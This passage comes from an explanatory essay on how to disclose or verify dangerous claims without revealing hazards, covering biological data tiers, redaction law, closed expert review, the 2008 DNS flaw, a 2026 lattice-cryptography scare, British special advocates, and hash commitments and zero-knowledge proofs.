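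*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Higher levels are for data that could teach an AI model more about causing a pandemic, and level 4 covers data on changes that make viruses from the most worrying families more dangerous than the natural versions. During a serious outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

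The case for controlling data rests on a few early experiments. When the developers of two biological models left certain viral data out of the training, the models performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same authors then trained one of these models further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting their sequences. These results suggest that the data matter, but they also show why a developer's caution may not be enough, because anyone who can download the missing data can add them back.

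Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the levels are mostly a hypothesis. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous capabilities. But some existing models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If such predictions become good enough, models could learn the most dangerous capabilities from data on the lower levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the scheme.

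For the higher levels, they propose *trusted research environments*, secure computer systems in which approved researchers run their own programs on the data. The data stay inside, and a result can leave only after somebody has checked it. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way. For withheld arguments, this is more useful than a redacted paper because a sceptic could run an analysis the claimant never thought of and take away a harmless answer, such as "the effect disappears when I exclude one experiment". The sceptic would still need approval, and nobody has shown that such systems can handle the training of a large AI model.

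*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello's similar proposal for the AI tools themselves, which would base access on how risky each tool is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the data levels as a proposal, so there is no experience yet to show how often officials would restrict something harmless.

### A warning with its reasons attached

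Pannu also took part in a warning that withheld very little. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and several of them helped write an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then spread through much of the living world. David Relman, who withheld the name of the chatbot that alarmed him, was also one of the 38.

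They gave two main reasons for speaking up when they did. First, they saw a chance to prevent the danger before it existed. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and they thought doing so was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Second, they wanted a broad discussion among scientists, funders, companies, governments and the public. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create one.

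This request would have been hard to make in secret. The people most likely to create a mirror bacterium were well-meaning researchers who found the problem interesting. Kate Adamala, one of the authors, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped because of the risk. No small group could have privately warned every chemist who might later have the same idea, and researchers seldom give up a promising project because a stranger says it is dangerous but won't explain why. They would want to check the argument for mistakes. The authors had been sceptical at first themselves, and the report let other immunologists and ecologists go through the same reasoning.

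Publication still carried a risk, since a government that wanted a terrible weapon could read the report too. But that risk is much smaller when nobody can act on the report for ten years. The bird flu papers, by contrast, described viruses that already existed and that a competent laboratory could have copied. Pannu's support for restrictions on some viral data is therefore consistent with having argued at length in public about mirror life. The same reasoning supports openness only for a limited time, because detailed advice on building mirror cells could become hazardous as the technology improves.

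### Who decides, and how to object

In each of these cases, people had to invent a procedure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie, proposes a standing one for AI safety research. It starts with four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which researchers announce at once that something exists and why they are holding it back. Researchers can assign different parts of a study to different levels. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish a trial's plan and results but not how they make the drug.

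A committee decides each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer if the researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If the claim would justify releasing an AI system, the decision goes to a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes.

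The committee has to sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible this is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure applies;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If a part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. If the committee does approve it, a public log records the level, the categories of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad or badly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

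Some of these appeals would be much easier to make than others. An outsider can see from the log that a review is six months late or that two members work for the same company. It is harder to show that a restriction is too broad when the log gives only the category of the missing material. Navaie's form also needs a sixth part, on what defenders and critics would lose if the material stayed secret. The bird flu board changed its mind partly because the details could help people monitoring the virus, and a committee could fill in all five existing parts perfectly without considering that kind of benefit.

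Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted different readers to have access to different parts of a risk model. The public would get the broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would get the detailed scenarios and numbers, depending on their legal role and security clearance. The participants also warned that a company that reveals a danger before anyone has a defence may face lawsuits or a damaged reputation, so even an honest company has a reason to keep quiet besides the risk of helping attackers. They suggested legal protection for people who report such risks in good faith. One example they drew on was an American system in which NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems, which airlines had been reluctant to give directly to their regulator.

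### What AI companies may black out

California already has a law that covers redaction, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The governor signed it in September 2025, three months after the release of a report he had requested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more public information from AI companies and more third-party testing.

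Developers may redact these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The description matters because the law treats commercial secrets and dangerous ones alike. A reader who sees only a redaction can't tell whether it hides instructions for making a weapon or a training method that competitors could copy. A developer can make the difference clear by writing "we removed two test questions because they name a pathogen," but the law doesn't require an outsider to check that explanation before publication. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. This penalty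 applies to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so one violation would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is stricter on this point. It sets out a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company's report can meet each of the standard's 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. One criterion is that the report include an example question from the test with a sample answer. The company can black out large parts of both if enough remains to show how difficult the task is. In the paper's example of how to do this, the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps are removed, but readers still learn what kind of task it was, roughly how many words are missing from each place, and that the question was of about average difficulty for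 the test.

A company can leave out other hazardous details and still get credit, but it has to confirm in the report that it has shown those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party has to provide a statement about them. Several developers already share many details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so this would often mean adding a public statement to an existing private arrangement.

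McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could run a badly designed test, describe it clearly and score well. Clear reporting is still progress for outsiders, who can criticise a badly designed test once they know how it worked.

### The redactor chooses what is missing

A weakness of these arrangements is that the person who decides what to remove is often the person who wants readers to believe the rest. In the four-step example, the claimant had a good reason to hide the secret method. If the claimant also suspects that the 40% is too high, that is a second reason to hide the method, but the explanation will mention only the first. An honest claimant may not notice which reason influenced the decision more.

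A justified redaction can still mislead. Suppose the claimant tested the secret method five times and it worked twice. The published version might say that "laboratory tests support this step" and black out the description of the tests as hazardous. Every redacted passage contains something dangerous, but readers never learn that three tests failed, which would have been safe to publish. It therefore helps to ask how many tests there were and how many succeeded.

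Redactions are more credible when someone other than the claimant chooses them. The advisory board, rather than Fouchier or Kawaoka, recommended what to remove from the bird flu papers. Rules written in advance also help, because a claimant who has to follow the five data levels can't invent a new category for an awkward result.

Random checks are another possibility, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends them for research materials in general. Suppose a document has 40 redactions, four of which hide something embarrassing rather than dangerous. An inspector who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking ten raises the chance to 70%. California requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, which makes such checks possible during that time, but it doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

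Inspecting a random sample of a document's redactions can reveal only material that was marked as redacted. If the claimant never wrote down three failed tests, or deleted the paragraph about them without marking the deletion, the document looks complete and an inspector checking the redactions won't find them. Finding them requires someone who can read the laboratory's own records and question the people who did the work.

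## Review by a few trusted outsiders

In a closed review, a few outsiders examine the full argument, and can read a laboratory's records and question its researchers. They then tell the public their conclusions but not the details, so nothing dangerous is published. If the public has good reason to trust the reviewers, the review can make a withheld claim much more credible, although nobody else can evaluate the claim any better than before.

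### What a verdict adds

Suppose, as an illustration, that a listener gives a withheld claim a 36% chance of being true, as in the earlier example, which is odds of 5:9. A reviewer then reads the full argument and confirms it. If this reviewer confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the listener should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises belief to about 71%. If a second reviewer, equally good and working independently, also confirms the claim, the odds become

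5/9 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 11.25,

or about 92%.

The first reviewer rejects 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so a rejection would have cut belief to about 6%. Confirmation is evidence only because the reviewer might well have rejected the claim. An endorsement from a famous scientist who confirms 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones would raise belief from 36% to just 38%.

A second reviewer who only copies the first adds no evidence, so belief stays at 71%. Real reviewers are often partly independent. If the second copies the first reviewer half the time and otherwise judges independently, they will repeat a confirmation for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so a second confirmation raises belief to 80%. Reviewers should therefore write down their conclusions before they talk to each other.

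Even at 92%, the listener can't look for a mistake that both reviewers missed or work out a defence. Listeners can also easily read too much into a verdict. In the four-step example of the previous section, reviewers might establish beyond doubt that the secret method works but know nothing about how likely anyone is to try it, so their verdict wouldn't improve the claimant's guess about that likelihood.

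### Dan Kaminsky's warning

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use to find it. An attacker could use the flaw to plant false addresses, so that people who typed their bank's name correctly would reach the attacker's copy of the site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected many companies' products.

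Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, about the flaw, and on 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. The companies worked in secret and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious but did not explain it. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days and promised to give the details at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August.

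Many experts were sceptical. They had known for years that attackers could sometimes forge DNS answers, and the patch used a defence that some DNS software already had. They thought Kaminsky might have rediscovered an old problem and found a good way to advertise his talk. Thomas Ptacek, of the security company Matasano, was among those who publicly doubted that there was anything new.

Kaminsky responded by explaining the flaw privately to Ptacek and another critic, Dino Dai Zovi. Both changed their minds almost immediately. Ptacek admitted to his readers that Kaminsky had been right and told them to install the patch.

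This was better evidence than praise from Kaminsky's friends. Suppose a hostile reviewer would confirm 80% of true claims but only 5% of false ones. Confirmation then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, which raises a listener's probability from 36% to 90%, nearly as much as confirmation from two of the ordinary reviewers would. The critics had also staked some of their own reputation on the opposite view, so they had something to lose by changing their minds.

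The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a guess about how the flaw worked. He objected to the ban on speculation because it might make the public think nobody else could work the flaw out. Matasano had an explanation ready to publish once the details were public. Somebody at the company posted it that day, confirming that Flake was essentially right. Matasano quickly took the post down and Ptacek apologised, but others had already copied it. Working attack code appeared within days, and before the end of the month attackers had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas.

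The delay still helped. Kaminsky reported that 86% of the people who used the test on his website between 8 and 13 July had vulnerable systems, compared with 52% on 24 July. These people were not a random sample, and some of the later patching was probably a reaction to the leak. But many networks had installed the fix before attackers had the code.

The episode supports using critics as reviewers but also shows a risk. By briefing Ptacek, Kaminsky persuaded people who would not have taken his word for it, but he also gave the secret to the company that later leaked it. Flake would presumably have published his guess anyway. Without Matasano's post, attackers would have had to test that guess themselves, though a skilled attacker might have done so quickly.

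### The encryption scare of 2026

A much more confusing case began in November 2026. Most encryption on the internet relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built such a computer, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already approved replacements. Two of the most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. For about a week, much of the public did not know whether to expect an attack on RSA or an attack on lattices, which would threaten the replacements instead.

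On 16 November the AI company Anthropic privately shared its new findings about lattices with several outside cryptographers, according to Eurasia Review. An unreleased version of its AI model, Claude, had produced the findings. Word spread among specialists after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month. On 20 November Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, published an article asking AI companies to give academics access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

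The rumours soon moved from lattices to RSA. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both of the leading AI companies had a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them, and later struck the comment out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). On 26 November *Nature* published an explainer on whether AI had cracked internet encryption, whose headline described the breakthrough as a rumour.

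On Friday 27 November Aaronson gave a more careful account. He said he had specific information that a major theoretical result was coming and that it would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that he had also heard rumours of further-reaching breaks. The reassuring part was correct for the papers that followed, but it attracted less attention than the rest. The next day an app developer wrote that he had heard an AI company had cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the usual size. Elon Musk replied that he had heard this "from a few people".

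That weekend 21 cryptographers put up a website for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which offers advice on how to disclose a break and tell the people it affects. The cryptographers, who included Peikert, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, took part as individuals rather than for their employers. The site's statements section contained only the words "Forthcoming statement". Early on Sunday 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the site. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and people were guessing that Anthropic was about to announce something terrible. Weis then explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.

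Attempts to say less also attracted attention. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that, hours after Weis's post, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed the title of one session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The change fuelled more speculation. As with the Smyth report, it was a mistake to remove a few words from a public document, because the removal showed people which words mattered.

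On Monday 30 November, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing. Hours later, Anthropic published four papers. The main one described a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm would be faster than earlier methods for enormous keys, but at the key sizes people use, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are also impractical. The paper did not concern RSA. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, although they lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the two standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in a less efficient kind.

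The review group published its assessment the same day. It concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" (quoted by The Block), and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. A delay would leave them relying on older methods that a much smaller quantum computer could break. The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, so its verdict applied only to the attack as it stood.

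The group estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Some news sites lost the superscript. A copy of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) has "21000" and gives it as the number of quantum bits in the computer instead of the number of operations. Engineers might plausibly build a computer with 21,000 quantum bits one day. The same article adds that the machine would need more atoms than the universe contains, so an attentive reader could tell something was wrong.

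According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published a version of its main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Human reviewers were still needed. A July post on Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), had warned that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem. A bank also can't decide whether to change its software just from knowing that a theorem about lattices is correct. The group's main contribution was to work out what the mathematics meant for systems in use.

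For these four papers, closed review lasted two weeks. After that, everyone could read the argument, and people who distrusted the group could check its reasoning against the papers.

### What the US agencies may have meant

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the joint statement cited earlier as an example of declared withholding. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), US AI companies had recently disclosed the unnamed discoveries, and the agencies had assessed the situation with those companies.

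Many readers compared two phrases from that day. The NSA separately called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the three agencies said jointly that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (both quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The phrases are compatible, because a threat that will only matter in five years can still be significant. Read strictly, the joint statement also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so a few systems could still face an immediate threat.

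The agencies were probably not describing the papers of 30 November. Their wording could cover those papers, since ML-KEM is already in use, but they wanted organisations to adopt the new standards faster, which would be an odd response to a discovery that threatened only those standards. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, also said that he had been briefed on something unrelated to Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. He could not give all the details, but advised people to treat anything that relied on RSA or elliptic curves as affected.

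This advice is some evidence of a weakness in the older methods, but it is far from proof that somebody has broken them. The discovery might reduce the resources needed for an attack that remains impractical, make a future quantum attack easier, or affect only unusual ways of using RSA. Prince might also have named a broad category to avoid revealing a narrow one. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had read a draft of Anthropic's work, thought the warning was serious but did not justify panic. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that he called the claim that elliptic curves were broken a hypothesis.

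Cloudflare's behaviour is a further clue. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that the company brought forward its deadline for moving entirely to the new standards from 2029 to 2027, and a company seldom gives itself two years less for a large engineering project without a reason. But Cloudflare sells security services and may gain from public concern, and it described faster AI research as an additional reason to hurry.

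The review group's reassurance doesn't help here, because the group had assessed only the published papers. The public knew of no outside critic who had seen the evidence for the agencies' warning. The only reviewers it knew of were government bodies and the companies that had made the discoveries.

The NSA's record on unexplained advice about encryption is mixed. In the 1970s it influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard without saying why, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics published a powerful method of attack and found that the design resisted it unusually well, because the designers had already known about the method. But the NSA had also favoured a key that critics rightly thought too short. Later it promoted a random number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a deliberate back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014. A listener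 with no other information could reasonably take the warning of 2 December seriously without feeling sure of it.

Most organisations did not need to be sure about the secret discoveries, because the agencies asked them to speed up a change that NIST, the review group and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre already recommended on public grounds. The discoveries matter mainly to those who must decide whether to spend a lot more to finish two years earlier.

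### Should Anthropic have spoken sooner?

Several people blamed the AI companies' silence for the panic. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show". Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and why people like him had to reassure the public that the result did not affect major cryptocurrencies. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal.

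In *How to Respond*, Knodel (2026) defends the private review. She would have preferred everyone to wait for the disclosure "instead of engaging in breathless commentary", and thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She also notes the irony that a group founded to give calm advice fed the speculation just by announcing itself.

It makes sense to check a result like this before publishing it, because the first version might be wrong or the attack might need less computation than its discoverers think. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that in an earlier case, Claude helped to find a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If Anthropic had published the lattice papers on 16 November without review, readers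 would have had the mathematics but no independent opinion of what it meant for ML-KEM.

But this justifies withholding the papers, not every fact about them. By 27 November, Aaronson was telling the public that the coming result would not endanger deployed systems. Anthropic could have said the same, added that the work was about lattices rather than RSA, and given a publication date, all without helping an attacker.

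A possible objection is that if a company denies false rumours, its silence will confirm true ones. If it says "we have not broken RSA" whenever that is true, then the first time it declines to comment, people will conclude that it has. Some organisations therefore never confirm or deny anything. This is a reason not to answer questions about RSA, but Anthropic could still have described its own lattice papers without commenting on other work.

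Silence can also benefit the company. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours. There is no evidence that Anthropic stayed silent for this reason, and other news may have affected the price. But an outside body could have calmed people more easily, because nobody could suspect it of enjoying the publicity.

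Eurasia Review suggests that AI companies and independent reviewers publish a short, dated assessment whenever a credible and widely discussed discovery is under review. It would cover what the reviewers have established, who checked it, which conclusions are unsupported, whether anyone needs to act, and when to expect an update. The review group could have published one on 29 November instead of "Forthcoming statement". Even "we are reviewing a theoretical result about lattices and know of no practical break" would have been far more reassuring than a list of 21 famous cryptographers with no statement.

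### Secret evidence in British courts

British courts have faced a harder version of the same problem. The government may want to deport a suspected terrorist or restrict their movements, using evidence that would expose an informant if the suspect saw it. In a closed hearing, the judge sees the evidence but the suspect and their own lawyers do not.

Since 1997 the law has provided for a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance who represents the suspect's interests in the closed part of the case. The special advocate can read the secret evidence, question the government's witnesses, and argue that the evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it. This goes further than the private reading that the trial judge wanted in *Reynolds*, because somebody in the room has the job of finding mistakes. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to be acting in two cases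 noticed that the government's accounts of a forged passport were inconsistent, which a judge who saw only one of the cases could not have noticed.

The main weakness is that once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the suspect without permission. Suppose the evidence is that the suspect met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 March. The suspect may have been in hospital that day and be able to prove it, but the special advocate won't find out if nobody may mention Leeds or 4 March to the suspect.

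In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights and then the House of Lords partly solved this problem. The Lords' case concerned control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. The Lords held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if the sources stay secret. In practice the suspect usually gets a summary. If the government won't disclose enough, it can't rely on the evidence. It revoked the order against one of the men in the case rather than tell him more.

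This right does not extend to every closed hearing. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a man who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination had no automatic right to the same level of detail, because his liberty was not at stake. Parliament extended closed hearings to other civil cases in 2013, although many special advocates objected that the procedure was inherently unfair. In another 2011 case, the judge Lord Kerr had warned that evidence "which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead", even when it seems persuasive.

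A reviewer of a withheld risk argument could work in much the same way. Someone like David Thorstad could read a safe summary and send objections to a reviewer with access to the details, who could put them to the claimant and then tell the public which ones the claimant had answered. The analogy is imperfect because a suspect knows things about their own movements that the government doesn't, while an outside critic may have no such private knowledge. But the critic may know things about vaccines or factory equipment that the claimant has overlooked.

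### Who reviews, and what they may say

If the claimant chooses the reviewers, the public needs to know how many there were. Suppose the claimant shows the argument to five of the ordinary reviewers from the first example and announces only that a reviewer has confirmed it. At least one of the five will almost certainly confirm a true claim, but there is also a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will confirm a false claim. The announcement should raise belief from 36% to only 45%, not 71%. The claimant can avoid this suspicion by naming the reviewers before they read anything, or by asking a scientific academy to choose them.

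Anthropic chose which cryptographers would see its drafts, and the review group's independence is less clear than its formal status suggests. Weis said it was not an Anthropic group, but Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* describes it as having worked with Anthropic on the review, and several members had seen the findings before the group existed. But the members had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic from embarrassment, and Peikert had publicly criticised AI companies' lack of openness ten days before. The papers are also now public, so any cryptographer can embarrass the group by finding a mistake in its assessment.

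The number of reviewers matters less than their independence. With the figures used above, a third independent confirmation raises belief from 92% to 98%, and later ones add very little. Each additional reviewer also increases the risk of a leak, as in the unilateralist's curse. For a very dangerous mechanism, two or three people who disagree about most things would be better than a large panel of colleagues.

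Reviewers also have to be free to say they are not convinced. Suppose three people review an argument, and one endorses it while the other two say nothing. A listener's belief in the argument should be 71% if the other two were too busy to finish, but about 4% if they rejected it and a contract forbids them to say so. A listener who can't tell these cases apart learns little from the endorsement. A non-disclosure agreement can protect the mechanism and still allow reviewers to publish a sentence such as "I read the full argument and think the probability is too high."

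Anonymity causes a milder problem. Before Anthropic published its papers, three researchers who had reviewed them told NPR, on condition of anonymity, that the attack was completely impractical. Listeners had to trust NPR's judgement that they were competent and independent. This was tolerable for a few hours but would be a poor basis for a permanent secret, because nobody could examine the reviewers' track records or ask who paid them.

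A verdict is more useful when the reviewers also describe the work behind it. They can say how long they spent, whether they saw the original records or only a presentation, whether they asked about failed tests, and whether they checked that the mechanism works or only that the reasoning seemed sensible. None of this would help an attacker, and it helps the public decide whether the reviewers are more like the one who confirms 20% of false claims or the one who confirms 90%.

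Reviewers are much less likely to misjudge some claims than others. The post on Green's blog contrasts the AES attack, which was hard to verify, with the same research project's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The HAWK attack took only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could check whether it recovered the secret keys. Sharing such code could be dangerous if people already relied on the system. For some claims of this kind, a claimant can avoid sharing it, as Google did when it backed a result about quantum attacks with a cryptographic proof.

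## Proving a dangerous claim without revealing it

In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia and a rival set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of his, which were cubic equations, and so convinced people that he had a general method without telling them what it was. Aaronson recalled such contests in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* when Google announced in March 2026 that it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Google could not demonstrate its method as Tartaglia had, because nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run the attack, so it published a zero-knowledge proof to convince people that the method existed without revealing it.

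### How a proof can give nothing else away

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, Ben is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Anna says that one is red and the other green. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). After 20 correct answers Ben should believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

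Ben learns nothing about which is which because he already knew the right answer to every question. He could have written the whole conversation himself, so a recording of it would not convince his sister. Anna and Ben might have agreed on the answers beforehand. A proof for the general public therefore needs questions that the person giving the proof could not have arranged.

Computer scientists invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Bischoff notes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that one can be made for any proof that somebody could verify.

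### Hash commitments

A hash commitment is simpler and shows much less. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts with the same string.

Mara, the treasure-hunt helper, could hash a description of her shortcut, pin the resulting string to the church door, and publish the description after the hunt. Anyone could then hash the description and check that it produced the same string. She should add random characters to the description before hashing it, or a prankster could hash the name of every building in the village until one matched.

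Scientists did something similar long before computers. In the 1670s Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later. But an anagram can have several solutions. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a statement that Mars had two moons.

Mara's matching strings prove only that she had the description before the hunt. They don't show whether the shortcut works or what else she committed to. Someone could commit to a separate prediction for each horse in a race, then reveal only the correct one.

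Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, so the company could discuss only a few. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes for some undisclosed flaws and promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

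Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Withdrawn entries stay on the list and are marked as such, which makes it harder to commit to many conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. An outsider can be sure only that the text existed by the time someone outside the company saw its hash.

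The evidence that the flaws are real comes from people at outside security firms, who had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. A hash of one of the 367 findings they did not confirm would have looked just as convincing as a hash of a confirmed one.

### Google's claim about elliptic curves

Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A user picks a secret number *k*, takes a fixed point on a curve, and adds it to itself *k* times using a special rule for adding points. The result is the user's public key. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the public key to *k*, but a large quantum computer could, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Whoever ran the computer could then spend the user's money.

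The size of the computer needed depends on the *circuit*, the list of quantum operations that carries out the method. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, claimed that either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates would be enough. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that take up most of the running time. The best earlier attack by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits.

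They also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in minutes. If it did part of the work in advance, it could find *k* about nine minutes after receiving a public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

The same team had published its earlier improvements to attacks on RSA in full. This time it thought publishing a detailed circuit could help criminals or hostile governments. Coordinated disclosure usually allows a few months for a fix, but replacing the cryptography in a whole currency takes years. Saying nothing also seemed dangerous, because people who overestimated the resources an attack requires might put off replacing the vulnerable cryptography.

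Publishing the numbers alone might have done harm too. A cryptocurrency's value depends on people's trust in it, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it could itself be a kind of attack. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs as well.

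Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement about a year earlier, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had meant to publish it as usual, but for the first time met objections. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

### What the proof established

The proof covers only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. Babbush and colleagues proved that they had a circuit with a particular hash, that it used at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total, and that it added points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs. They proved the same for a second circuit with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

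To do this, they wrote a computer program that simulates a circuit on the test inputs, counts its qubits and gates, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count is too high. It doesn't need a quantum computer, because circuits of this type are easy to simulate one input at a time. They ran the program on the secret circuit inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that produces a short proof that a program ran properly on some hidden input. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuit.

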